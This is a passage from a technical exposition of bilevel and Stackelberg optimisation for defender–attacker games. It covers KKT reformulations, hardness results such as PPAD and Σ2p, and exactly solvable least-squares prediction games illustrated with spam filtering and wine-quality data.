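The standard way to avoid listing responses is to describe a best response by equations and inequalities. These are the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, or KKT conditions, which extend the rule that the slope is zero at a maximum to problems with constraints. Suppose the attacker maximises u_A(α, β) subject to constraints g_j(α, β) ≤ 0. The conditions are:

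∇u_A = Σ_j μ_j ∇g_j,

μ_j ≥ 0, g_j ≤ 0 and μ_j g_j = 0 for every j,

where the gradients are with respect to β. Each *multiplier* μ_j measures how hard constraint j holds the attacker back. The last equation, called *complementarity*, allows μ_j to be positive only if β lies exactly on the limit set by constraint j.

In the jump example, the constraints are β ≤ 1 and −β ≤ 1, and the conditions become:

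α = μ_1 − μ_2, μ_1(β − 1) = 0 and μ_2(β + 1) = 0.

If α is positive, μ_1 must be positive, so β = 1. If α is negative, β = −1. If α is zero, both multipliers are zero and any β is allowed. The defender can now maximise −β − α² over α, β and the multipliers together, which gives α = 0 and β = −1. This is the optimistic solution, because the defender chooses β when the attacker is indifferent.

The replacement is valid if the KKT conditions hold at every best response and nowhere else. For them to hold at every best response, the constraints must satisfy a *constraint qualification*, a condition under which their gradients correctly describe the allowed choices near each point. Convex constraints meet this condition if some choice satisfies all of them strictly.

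To exclude everything else, u_A must be concave in β and the constraints convex. Minimising −u_A is then a convex problem. Suppose β satisfies the KKT conditions and β′ is any other allowed choice. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so:

u_A(β′) − u_A(β) ≤ ∇u_A · (β′ − β) = Σ_j μ_j ∇g_j · (β′ − β) ≤ Σ_j μ_j (g_j(β′) − g_j(β)) ≤ 0.

The second inequality uses the convexity of the constraints. The last inequality holds because μ_j g_j(β) is zero and μ_j g_j(β′) is never positive. So β′ cannot be better than β, and β is a best response.

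Salas gives an example of what can happen without a constraint qualification. A follower minimises x²y subject to y² ≤ 0, so his only choice is y = 0. The leader minimises (x − 1)² + y², so her best choice is x = 1. But the KKT conditions require x² + 2μy = 0, and with y = 0 this forces x = 0. The reformulated problem therefore has a minimum of 1, although the true minimum is 0.

Even a valid reformulation can be hard to solve. Complementarity requires that, for each inequality constraint, either the multiplier is zero or the constraint is at its limit, so m constraints give up to 2^m combinations. Sinha, Malo and Deb (2017) note in *A Review on Bilevel Optimization* that these conditions make the single-level problem a mixed-integer program, which branch-and-bound search can take exponential time to solve.

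*Disciplined Bilevel Programming* passes the reformulated problem to standard nonlinear solvers instead. The problem is generally nonconvex even when the defender's functions are convex, so they may find only a local optimum. A local optimum of the reformulated problem may not be one in the original game. According to *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* (2019), this can happen even when the follower's problem is convex, if several sets of multipliers fit the same response.

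The pessimistic version has no equally simple reduction. For each α, the defender would have to find the attacker's best response that is worst for the defender, which Sinha and colleagues describe as essentially a three-level task.

### False responses in nonconvex problems

If the attacker's problem is not convex, his KKT conditions can also hold at local maxima, at minima and at saddle points. An example by the economist James Mirrlees shows how badly this can mislead the defender. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, state it as two costs, which become these utilities when the signs are reversed:

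u_D = −(α − 2)² − (β − 1)²,

u_A = α·exp(−(β + 1)²) + exp(−(β − 1)²).

For positive α, the attacker's utility has two peaks, one of height roughly α near β = −1 and one of height roughly 1 near β = 1. The defender would like α = 2 and β = 1, but once α exceeds 1, the peak near β = −1 is higher and the attacker moves there. Her best commitment is therefore α = 1, where the peaks are equally high and the attacker breaks the tie in her favour with β ≈ 0.957. This gives her a utility of about −1.

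There are no constraints here, so the KKT conditions only require the slope of u_A to be zero, which is true at the top of both hills, not just the higher one. The reformulated problem therefore allows α to be almost 2 while β stays near 0.9, where the defender's utility would be about −0.01. If she commits to α = 2, the attacker actually moves to β ≈ −0.98, and she gets about −3.9, much worse than the −1 she could have had.

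The errors tend to overstate the defender's payoff, because the reformulation lets her pick whichever candidate response suits her best. A method that searches the reformulated problem can also miss the true solution. In Mirrlees's example, the true solution is not even a stationary point of the reformulated problem, since the defender can apparently improve on it by raising α and following the lower hill.

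Bai and colleagues repair the first-order conditions by applying them on only one side of the jump. In this example, if α is at most 1 and β is at least 0.5, the conditions have no false solutions and the true optimum satisfies them again. This extends the theory of optimality conditions to many nonconvex problems. But to search for the optimum this way, the defender would have to know where the attacker's response jumps.

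Another reformulation avoids false responses by requiring u_A(α, β) ≥ V(α), where V(α) is the highest utility the attacker can get against α. In Mirrlees's example at α = 2, the false response gives the attacker about 1.04, while V(2) is about 2.02, so the constraint rules it out. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) describes this version as equivalent to the original problem for both local and global solutions. But V is generally not smooth and rarely has a formula. To compute V(α), the defender has to find the attacker's global maximum, which is the problem she was trying to avoid.

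### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms don't need gradients or convexity. They keep a population of candidate solutions, combine and randomly alter the better ones, and discard the worse ones. In a *nested* version, the outer algorithm searches over the leader's choices and solves the follower's problem again for each candidate.

*Test Problem Construction for Single-Objective Bilevel Optimization* (2014), an earlier paper by Sinha, Malo and Deb, measured how much computation this takes on 12 artificial problems. The figures below are medians over 11 runs on the simplest problem, in which the follower's task is convex. The variable counts include both players' choices.

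| Variables in total | Leader's candidates | Evaluations of the follower's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 668 | 375,488 |
| 10 | 2,534 | 1,623,356 |
| 20 | 5,248 | 5,262,456 |

The algorithm solved all 12 problems with five variables. With 20 variables, it solved five of them in every run and one more in 63% of runs, and it failed on the other six.

Sinha and colleagues write in their 2017 review that the number of follower problems grows exponentially with the number of leader variables. Growth was slower on the simplest test problem, where evaluations of the attacker's objective rose about fourfold from five to ten variables and about threefold from ten to 20. Even at that slower rate, the wine game's 35,904 variables would require more than a trillion evaluations, which is prohibitive. This is a rough extrapolation from an easy problem, and the algorithm failed on the harder ones at 20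 variables.

When the players' interests conflict, an inner search that stops at a poor local optimum may also make the leader's choice look better than it is. The outer algorithm then ranks that choice above others whose follower problems it solved correctly. Sinha and colleagues built one of the test problems to provoke this error. Their algorithm solved it at all three sizes, but it had to find the follower's global optimum reliably.

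An algorithm can reduce the number of evaluations by solving the follower's problem for a few of the leader's choices and fitting a simple function, such as a quadratic, to the responses. It then searches with this approximation and returns to nested search where the fit is poor. A quadratic cannot reproduce a response that jumps from −1 to 1, so the method probably saves the fewest evaluations near the jump. *CR-BLEA* (2025), which tries to use fewer evaluations on unpromising candidates, reports that the number of evaluations still seriously limits the use of evolutionary algorithms on real bilevel problems.

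## How hard the continuous problem is in the worst case

An algorithm may fail to find the defender's best commitment because the algorithm is poor or because the problem is too hard for any algorithm. Complexity theory studies the second possibility. It counts a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. No known method finds the best commitment in polynomial time in every continuous game, even when all the functions are linear. A *stationary point*, where neither player can gain to first order by a small change, is a much weaker goal, but proofs from 2026 show that finding one can also be hard.

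### Finding the best commitment

In a bilevel linear program, both players have linear utilities and linear constraints, and the attacker can again have exponentially many extreme responses. Jeroslow proved in 1985 that deciding whether the leader can reach a given utility is NP-hard. Buchheim later proved that the problem is also in NP, meaning that a computer can quickly check a suitable proof of a "yes" answer (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026, *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*). The problem is therefore *NP-complete*.

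Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) prove in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* that the problem stays NP-complete even when the leader chooses a single number between 0 and 1. They encode n yes-or-no choices as the base-3 digits of that number and design a follower whose response recovers them. For example, 10/27 is 0.101 in base 3, so the follower responds with (1, 0, 1). The leader's utility depends on whether these choices satisfy a given logical formula, so finding her best number is as hard as satisfying the formula. With 50 choices, she has about 10^15 numbers to consider, some only 10^−24 apart, and a grid fine enough to separate them would need about 10^24 points.

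In the linear case, the difficulty depends more on the size of the follower's problem than on the size of the leader's. If the number of the follower's variables or constraints is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many variables the leader has.

Polynomial utilities make the problem harder still. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, prove that it is Σ2p-hard for polynomials of degree at most five. NP contains questions of the form "is there an x that passes this quick test?", while Σ2p contains questions of the form "is there an x that passes this quick test for every y?" Whether a defender has a commitment that withstands every attack is a question of the second form.

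The proof starts from a puzzle. Given the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 9, is there a whole number from 6 to 9 that no subset of them adds up to? The answer is yes, because no subset adds up to 8. Confirming this directly means checking all 16 subsets, and with 100 numbers there would be 2^100. In the bilevel version, the leader picks the target and the follower looks for a subset that adds up to it. Most researchers believe Σ2p is larger than NP. If so, a "yes" answer to a Σ2p-hard problem does not always have a short proof that a computer could check quickly.

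Linear games are just as hard if the variables must be whole numbers. Sugishita and Carvalho proved this for general whole numbers in 2026, resolving a question that had been open for more than 40 years. Rounding the players' choices to a grid can therefore move a linear game into a harder class.

### How smooth utilities produce a jagged value function

The *value function* gives the defender's utility as a function of her choice alone, with the attacker's response substituted in. It can jump when his response jumps, as it did in the example with u_A = αβ. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023) prove in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* that the value function is continuous if the defender's utility is continuous and the set of best responses is closed and bounded and moves continuously with α. If the set does not move continuously, some continuous utility for the defender gives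 a value function that jumps.

A simplified version of a construction by Bolte and colleagues shows how bad this can get. Let the attacker choose any real number β, with:

u_A = −(1 − αβ)² and u_D = 1 − αβ.

If the defender chooses any α other than zero, the attacker chooses β = 1/α and she gets 0. If she chooses α = 0, his choice has no effect and she gets 1. Her value function is 0 everywhere except at that single point, so she can't use its slope to find the point. If we replace α with a polynomial p(α), she gets 1 only where p(α) = 0, so she has to solve that equation to find an optimal choice.

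Limiting β to values between −1,000 and 1,000 makes this value function continuous but hardly helps the search, because the spike becomes a tent only 0.002 wide at the base and the function is still flat everywhere else.

Bolte and colleagues also prove a much more general result, stated for a leader who minimises a cost. Almost any cost function that is *lower semicontinuous*, meaning that it may jump but takes the lower value where it does, is exactly the value function of some bilevel problem with infinitely differentiable functions.

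The proof uses Hassler Whitney's theorem that every closed set is the set of zeros of some smooth function. Let h be a smooth function that is zero exactly on and above the graph of the desired cost function. The follower minimises h(α, β)², so every β on or above the graph is optimal for him. The leader's cost is β, and the follower breaks ties in her favour, so he picks the lowest such β, which lies on the graph.

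The Weierstrass function, which is continuous but has no defined slope at any point, can arise this way. So can the Cantor staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. A gradient method would get no useful information from either.

### Asking only for a stationary point

A developer who trains a neural network without an adversary also faces a nonconvex problem. She doesn't expect to find the global minimum, but she can settle for a stationary point, which gradient descent finds with a predictable amount of computation.

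Suppose the loss f lies between 0 and 1 and its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. A gradient step with step size 1/L then lowers f by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2L. Each step taken where the gradient is longer than ε therefore lowers f by more than ε²/(2L), so there can be at most 2L/ε² such steps. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 20,000 steps, regardless of how many weights the network has.

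The argument works because f is a *potential function*, a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. In a zero-sum game, the defender changes α to lower f and the attacker changes β to raise it. After both have moved, f may be higher or lower than before, so it no longer measures progress, and the players' choices can cycle.

If f is concave in β, the attacker's problem is easy to solve, so the defender can try to lower Φ(α), the highest loss the attacker can cause against α. *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound for the case in which f curves downwards in β by at least a fixed amount. The number of gradient evaluations needed is at least proportional to √κ/ε², where κ measures how unevenly f curves, and the best known methods match this bound up to logarithmic factors. Against this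 kind of attacker, the number of evaluations grows with the required accuracy at about the same rate as it does without an attacker.

The table compares how many times an algorithm must query f and its gradient to reach accuracy ε in d dimensions. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison, and the last row is its result.

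| Problem | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising a nonconvex function | stationary point | about 1/ε² |
| Convex–concave game | global solution | polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Nonconvex–concave game | local solution | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Nonconvex–nonconcave game | stationary point | exponential in d or 1/ε in the worst case |

Stationarity is a weak condition in games, as an example from *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows. The defender chooses α and the attacker chooses β, both between 0 and 1. The defender wants to minimize the loss (α − β)², and the attacker wants to maximize it. The defender's best commitment is α = 1/2, after which the attacker moves to 0 or 1 and the loss is 1/4. But every pair with α = β is stationary, because the loss has zero slope in both variables there, even though matching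 α is the attacker's worst possible response. The pair α = 1/2 and β = 1 is not stationary, because the defender would gain by moving towards 1 if the attacker did not move.

A stationary point can therefore be far from a solution of the Stackelberg game. The usual kinds of local solution are still stationary points, so an algorithm that reliably found local solutions would also find stationary points.

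### From joint constraints to independent ones

Smooth games on closed, bounded and convex sets always have approximate stationary points, so the difficulty lies in finding one rather than deciding whether one exists. The relevant complexity class for this search problem is *PPAD*.

The complexity class PPAD is defined by a search problem on a network of 2^N points. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of a path or another start. There must be one, because the first path has to end somewhere. A short program can compute the neighbours of any point, but the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a polynomial-time shortcut. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to this one, and a problem is *PPAD-hard* if it is at least as hard as all of them. Finding a Nash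 equilibrium of a finite two-player game is among the hardest problems in PPAD.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard and can take exponentially many queries. However, their players had joint constraints, meaning that one player's available choices depended on what the other had chosen. Such constraints are unusual in contests between learning systems. For example, a limit on how many examples a poisoner can plant does not depend on the developer's weights. Much of the hardness also came from the joint constraints. With them, the query bound holds even if f is concave in β, but such games can be solved in polynomial time when the constraints are independent.

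*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proves that the problem is also PPAD-hard with independent constraints, even if every variable lies between 0 and 1. The proof needed a new idea because the usual technique fails in zero-sum games.

Recent hardness proofs for Nash equilibria use imitation, starting from a function F for which it is hard to find a fixed point, a z with F(z) = z. One player tries to choose α close to F(β), and the other tries to choose β close to α. In equilibrium, β = α and α = F(β), so α is a fixed point of F. This is harder to arrange in a zero-sum game, because if the second player gains by copying α, the first gains by moving α away from β. Joint constraints had solved this problem by forcing the two players' choices to stay close.

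Bernasconi and Castiglioni let the players move apart and encode information in the distance between them. Their game contains a logic circuit with feedback loops. Each player controls a block of variables for every node of the circuit, and the node counts as 1 if the two blocks are far apart and as 0 if they are close. Finding values that satisfy all the gates is PPAD-hard.

The remaining difficulty is that the players might stay close at a node that should be 1. The proof cannot exclude this, because a fixed-point argument shows that the functions it needs always have some stationary points with the players together. It therefore hides a second PPAD-hard problem in each node, so that the players can wrongly stay together only at a solution to that problem. Every stationary point of the game then solves either the circuit or the hidden problem. Nodes also disturb each other through the gates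 that connect them, so each node has many copies with different built-in corrections, some of which nearly cancel the disturbance.

The proof also implies that probably no other easily computed quantity can replace f as a potential function for every descent–ascent problem. *PLS* is the class of problems in which every step improves a score until no neighbour is better, and *CLS* is the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD. Finding a stationary point of an ordinary function is one of the hardest problems in CLS. Descent–ascent is PPAD-hard, so a potential function that turned every descent–ascent problem into a local search would place all of PPAD inside CLS. Researchers believe that PPAD is larger than CLS.

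### Queries, quadratics and two dimensions

The February theorem rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if PPAD-hard problems have none, which nobody has proved. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues removed this condition for algorithms that learn about f only by querying its value and gradient, as gradient methods do. They added to the circuit a gate whose behaviour an algorithm can discover only by querying it. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d, even if the required accuracy ε shrinks only as a power of 1/d and computing time between queries is unlimited.

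The problem remains PPAD-hard even without the complicated functions used in these constructions. In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* for the case where f is a quadratic polynomial with no squared variables and each variable appears in at most three terms. Such a function is a straight line in each variable when the others are fixed. Products of one player's variable with the other's, such as α₁β₁, would not make the problem hard on their own, because f would be convex–concave. The hardness comes from products of variables belonging to the same player, such as α₁α₂. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached the quadratic result independently.

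In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest case, in which each player chooses one number, in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They proved that every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries to reach accuracy ε, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy multiplies this lower bound by ten. An algorithm can find a stationary point of a function of one variable by repeatedly halving an interval, and the same gain then takes about seven more halvings.

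They also proved that the two-variable game is CLS-hard, which makes an algorithm polynomial in log(1/ε) unlikely. This hardness is much milder than in high dimensions, because a grid search still works at moderate accuracy. It matters mainly when the players need many correct digits.

### Followers with a stable response

All these theorems concern the worst function in a class. The proofs use games that encode circuits or long paths, and they do not show that the loss of a real classifier under attack has such a structure. The high-dimensional theorems also require the accuracy to become finer as the dimension grows. A developer may need only a fixed accuracy, such as ε = 0.01, and *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed accuracy.

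The theorems also do not rule out methods that work when the follower has a unique response that changes smoothly with the leader's choice. The leader can then look for a stationary point of her value function, which accounts for his response. If the follower minimises a strongly convex cost, as in the wine game, standard methods find such a point under the usual smoothness conditions, though it may be only a local optimum.

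A unique follower response does not guarantee that the leader's problem is easy. Chen and colleagues construct a game in which the follower's cost is convex and has exactly one minimum, but is nearly flat in some directions. His variables form a chain, and each gradient step passes information from one variable to the next. The leader's cost depends only on the second half of the chain. Until information reaches that half, she sees a slope of zero and stays at α = 0, even though her value function, stated as a cost, is (α + 1)²/2, which has its minimum at α = −1.

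This defeats every algorithm that changes a variable only after finding a nonzero slope for it, including most standard bilevel methods. To defeat an algorithm that takes 1,000 leader steps, each with 100 follower steps, the chain needs 200,000 variables, and many neural networks have far more weights than that.

Chen and colleagues obtain a positive result without requiring the follower to have a unique response or a convex cost. They assume the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*, which requires the squared length of the gradient of the follower's cost to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between his current cost and the lowest possible cost. Wherever the gradient is zero, his cost is therefore the lowest possible, so he has no false responses like those in Mirrlees's example.

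For instance, suppose the follower picks two numbers and his cost is (β₁ + β₂ − α)². Every pair that adds up to α is a best response. These pairs form a line that moves steadily as α changes, and the condition holds. Under this condition and some further smoothness assumptions, Chen and colleagues find a stationary point of the value function with about 1/ε² gradient queries, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same dependence on ε as in ordinary nonconvex minimisation.

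*Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) extends the positive results to optimistic and pessimistic value functions that may have kinks. It shows that, under the PL condition, adding or subtracting a suitable quadratic makes these functions convex or concave, which is enough to compute approximate stationary points. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) allows a follower whose cost is convex but not strongly convex, provided the cost curves suitably near the solution. Its method solves a series of regularised problems, and any accumulation point of their stationary points is stationary for the original game.

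## Prediction games that can still be solved exactly

Algorithms find the defender's globally optimal commitment in one family of continuous games, even when the attacker chooses hundreds of millions of numbers. In these games, the defender publishes a linear model, the attacker is penalized for changing the data, and all losses and penalties are squared.

### Spam filtering as a prediction game

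Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, introduced the *Stackelberg prediction game* and tested it on spam filtering. The defender is an email provider who commits to a filter, a vector of weights α that gives each email a score. The model treats all senders, including honest ones, as a single attacker who sees the filter and rewrites the emails. The attacker wants low scores because the filter blocks high-scoring emails, but incurs a penalty for each email based on the squared distance between the old and new versions.

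The game is not zero-sum, because a fraudster's profit need not equal the email provider's loss. A filter built for the worst case may guard against changes that no spammer would gain from.

If the attacker's loss is a smooth convex function of the score, he has exactly one best response to each filter. He moves each email along the direction of α, since moving it in any other direction adds a penalty without changing the score. One of the email collections had 541,713 features, mostly words that an email might contain, but the attacker still has to choose only one number per email, the distance to move it.

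The defender then has to solve a single optimisation problem over the weights and these distances. This problem is generally not convex, and Brückner and Scheffer guarantee only that a standard solver can find a point satisfying the KKT conditions.

They tested their filters on four collections of real emails, the largest of which had 169,612 messages. For training, they repeatedly drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest 4,000 in each collection. They divided the later emails into 20 periods, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. The table shows how often their best version, which uses a logistic loss for the attacker, did significantly better or worse than another filter.

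| Compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, which ignores the attacker | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression, which ignores the attacker | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg filter for a worst-case attacker | 48 | 9 |
| Stackelberg filter with a linear loss for the attacker | 23 | 10 |
| Nash filter, which assumes simultaneous moves | 16 | 14 |

Most of the gain seems to come from expecting manipulation at all, since the Nash filter did almost as well. In the collection that covered only about three months, most filters performed similarly, probably because the emails had little time to change. The spammers in these collections had never seen the filters, so the experiment measures how well a filter keeps working as emails change over time, not how well it would work against someone who had studied it.

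The model also predicts how senders would react. At the lowest movement cost tested, the attacker added 14.6 words to the average spam email and deleted 17.6. For legitimate emails, the figures were 1.4 and 1.6, although the movement cost was the same for both. A legitimate email usually has a low score already, so its sender gains little by rewriting it.

### The attacker's response when all losses are squares

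The defender can find the global optimum if both players' losses are squares. Each data point has features x, a true value y and a target z, which is the prediction the attacker would like. He replaces x with β to minimise:

(α·β − z)² + γ|β − x|².

Here α·β is the model's prediction, |β − x| is the distance the data point moves, and γ sets how expensive movement is. Setting the gradient to zero gives:

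β = x + ((z − α·β)/γ) α.

The data point again moves along α. The right-hand side contains β only through the prediction α·β, which is a single number. Taking the product of both sides with α gives a linear equation for that number, and its solution is:

α·β*(α) = (α·x + sz)/(1 + s), where s = |α|²/γ.

The prediction after tampering is therefore a weighted average of the honest prediction α·x and the attacker's target z. Larger weights in α move the prediction towards z, because a small change to the data then has a bigger effect. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives the same expression with the Sherman–Morrison formula, a rule for inverting certain matrices.

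The defender now has to solve:

minimise Σ_i ((α·x_i + sz_i)/(1 + s) − y_i)² over α.

The defender's problem no longer contains the attacker's variables. For a dataset of 1,599 red wines with 11 features each, the attacker chooses 17,589 numbers, but the defender only has to search over her 11 weights. Her problem is still not convex, because s depends on α and appears in the denominator.

### One data point

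Suppose there is a single data point with x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 and γ = 4. The attacker's best response is 4/(4 + α²), so the model predicts 4α/(4 + α²).

| α | Attacker's response | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 | −1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

A defender who ignores the attacker picks α = 1, which fits the original data exactly. The attacker then lowers x to 0.8, and her loss is 0.04. If she picks α = 2 instead, he halves the original x, the doubled weight cancels the change, and her loss is zero.

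Gradient descent can miss this solution. If she starts at α = −3, her error is about 3.7 and falls toward 1 as α becomes more negative, so she keeps decreasing α and never reaches α = 2.

### From a fraction to a matrix condition

*Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (NeurIPS 2020) gave the first method that always finds the best weights. The method picks a candidate error μ, tests whether any weights can achieve a lower error, and uses the result to halve the range in which the lowest error can lie.

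To set up the test, treat s as a separate variable and add the constraint |α|²/γ = s. Let N(α, s) be the sum of the squares (α·x_i + sz_i − (1 + s)y_i)², which is the defender's error multiplied by (1 + s)². No weights achieve an error below μ if:

N(α, s) − μ(1 + s)² ≥ 0 whenever |α|²/γ − s = 0.

Both expressions are quadratic, and a result called the *S-lemma with equality* removes the constraint. It states that the condition holds exactly when there is some number λ for which:

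N(α, s) − μ(1 + s)² + λ(|α|²/γ − s) ≥ 0 for all α and s.

The second condition implies the first because the added term is zero whenever the constraint holds. The converse is not true for every pair of quadratics. Xia, Wang and Sheu (2014), in *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications*, show that if the constraint function takes both positive and negative values, the converse can fail only when that function is linear. For example, a² − b² is never negative when b = 0, but adding a multiple of b can't make it nonnegative everywhere. The constraint in the prediction game contains |α|², so it is not linear and the lemma applies.

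A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere if and only if the symmetric matrix of its coefficients is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. A *semidefinite program* optimises a linear function subject to such a condition, and known algorithms solve it efficiently to any desired accuracy. In tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the 2020 method had to solve about 30 such programs. They noticed that μ, like λ, enters the matrix linearly, so one program can find both by maximising μ. The matrix has n + 2 rows for n features, so it has 13 rows for the wines, regardless of how many wines there are.

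They then chose coordinates in which the matrix has nonzero entries only on its diagonal and in its last row and column. This splits the matrix condition into simple inequalities that form a *second-order cone program*, which is much faster to solve. For 1,000 data points with 2,000 features, the 2020 method took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds, plus 0.41 seconds to compute the coordinates. With that extra time included, the cone program was roughly 10,000 times faster than the 2020 method, about half the speed-up that the paper reports.

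For the red wines, Wang, Chen and colleagues simulated producers who wanted every wine to score at least 6, or at least 8 in a harsher version. The three exact methods had lower average squared error than ridge regression, which ignores the attacker, and than Brückner and Scheffer's formulation, whose solver may stop at a local optimum.

### Least squares on a sphere

A change of variables makes the matrix programs unnecessary. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, replace the weights with:

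u = 2α/(√γ(1 + s)) and v = (s − 1)/(s + 1).

The vector u has as many coordinates as α, and v is a single number. Since |u|² + v² = 1, the point (u, v) lies on a sphere of radius 1. Zero weights correspond to the bottom of the sphere, and larger weights lie higher up, approaching the top as their size goes to infinity. This map is called stereographic projection.

In the new variables, the prediction after tampering is:

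(√γ/2) u·x + ((1 + v)/2) z.

This is linear in u and v, so the fraction is gone. The defender now solves an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere.

In the one-point example, the prediction is u and the squared error is (u − 1)². The best weight, α = 2, gives s = 4/4 = 1, so u = 4/(2 × 2) = 1 and v = 0. It maps to the point (1, 0) on the unit circle, where the error is zero. The naive weight, α = 1, maps to (0.8, −0.6).

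The weight α = −3, from which gradient descent kept moving left without converging, maps to about (−0.92, 0.38). Descent along the circle also starts by moving towards weights that are larger in magnitude, but it passes over the top and comes down to (1, 0). It can do this because the top is an ordinary point on the circle, which the original variable could approach but never reach.

When the top is the only minimum, the defender has no best weights, because she can always improve a little by making them larger. Wang, Huang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that best weights exist.

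### Why the sphere problem has no duality gap

A sphere is not a convex set, so a local minimum on it need not be a global one. Duality gives a way to check. Write r for the point (u, v) and Q(r) for the defender's squared error, and choose any number λ. Now minimise:

Q(r) + λ(|r|² − 1) over all r, on or off the sphere.

The added term is zero on the sphere, so this minimum is a lower bound on the error there. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest error on the sphere and the highest lower bound that any λ gives. This problem has no gap, although nonconvex problems often have one.

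To see why, write Q(r) = rᵀHr + 2g·r + p, where the data determine the matrix H, the vector g and the number p. The quadratic part of the function to minimise then has the matrix H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. For a large λ, the function's graph is a steep bowl with its lowest point near the centre of the sphere. As λ decreases, the lowest point moves outwards. If the lowest point reaches the sphere while the graph is still a bowl, that point is the solution, because the function is no lower at any other point.

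The bowl may instead become flat in some direction before its lowest point reaches the sphere. One can then move along that direction to the sphere without changing the value. The lower bound again equals an error the defender can achieve, so there is no gap.

In the tiny wine game with a true score of 0.4, for example, γ = 1 and z = 0, so the squared error is (u/2 − 0.4)², which does not depend on v. The error is smallest at u = 0.8, and changing v while keeping u fixed leads to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). These points correspond to α = 2 and α = 0.5, the two equally good weights in that game.

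The argument also provides a test for any proposed solution. A point r with |r| = 1 is a global minimum if and only if there is a λ for which (H + λI)r = −g and H + λI has no negative eigenvalues. In the one-point example, H has eigenvalues 1 and 0, and (1, 0) passes with λ = 0. The point (−1, 0) satisfies the equation with λ = −2, but H + λI then has eigenvalues −1 and −2, so the point fails. It corresponds to α = −2, the worst possible weight.

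All of this depends on having a single quadratic constraint. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (2026) shows that, with several constraints, an S-lemma can hold for every quadratic objective only if a certain set built from the constraints is closed.

### Solvers and run times

Wang, Huang and colleagues solve the sphere problem with LTRSR, a method that repeatedly multiplies the data matrix by vectors. These multiplications can skip zeros in the data, which helps with text, where most words are absent from most documents. Among their tests with 15,000 data points and 30,000 features, the sparsest had one nonzero entry in 10,000. On that test, LTRSR took 0.037 seconds and the cone program took 991 seconds. The attacker can alter all 450 million entries, including the zeros.

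Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, use the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), which splits a problem into easier parts. It keeps two copies of the solution, r and t, and a correction c that records how far they disagree. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Find r by solving (H + (ρ/2)I)r = −g + (ρ/2)(t + c).
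2. Set t = (r − c)/|r − c|.
3. Add t − r to c.

The first step lowers the squared error while keeping r close to t + c, and ρ sets how close. The second step puts t back on the sphere. The matrix in the first step never changes, so the algorithm computes its Cholesky factorisation once and reuses it in every iteration.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on real datasets, including the red wines and 52,397 blog posts with 281 features each, and on synthetic data with up to 90,000 points and 30,000 features. On the wine, housing and insurance data, its squared error matched that of the cone program to within 0.01%. The table gives their run times in seconds for 15,000 points and 30,000 features.

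| Share of nonzero entries | Cone program | LTRSR | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 516 | 6.5 | 62.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 467 | 1.1 | 26.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 342 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

ADMM was faster than LTRSR only on the sparsest data. Even there, LTRSR was faster with 90,000 points, taking 2.8 seconds against ADMM's 9.0. LTRSR's time of 1.3 seconds is also puzzling, because Wang, Huang and colleagues reported 0.037 seconds for the same size and sparsity on an older computer. ADMM's lead may therefore depend on the software or settings.

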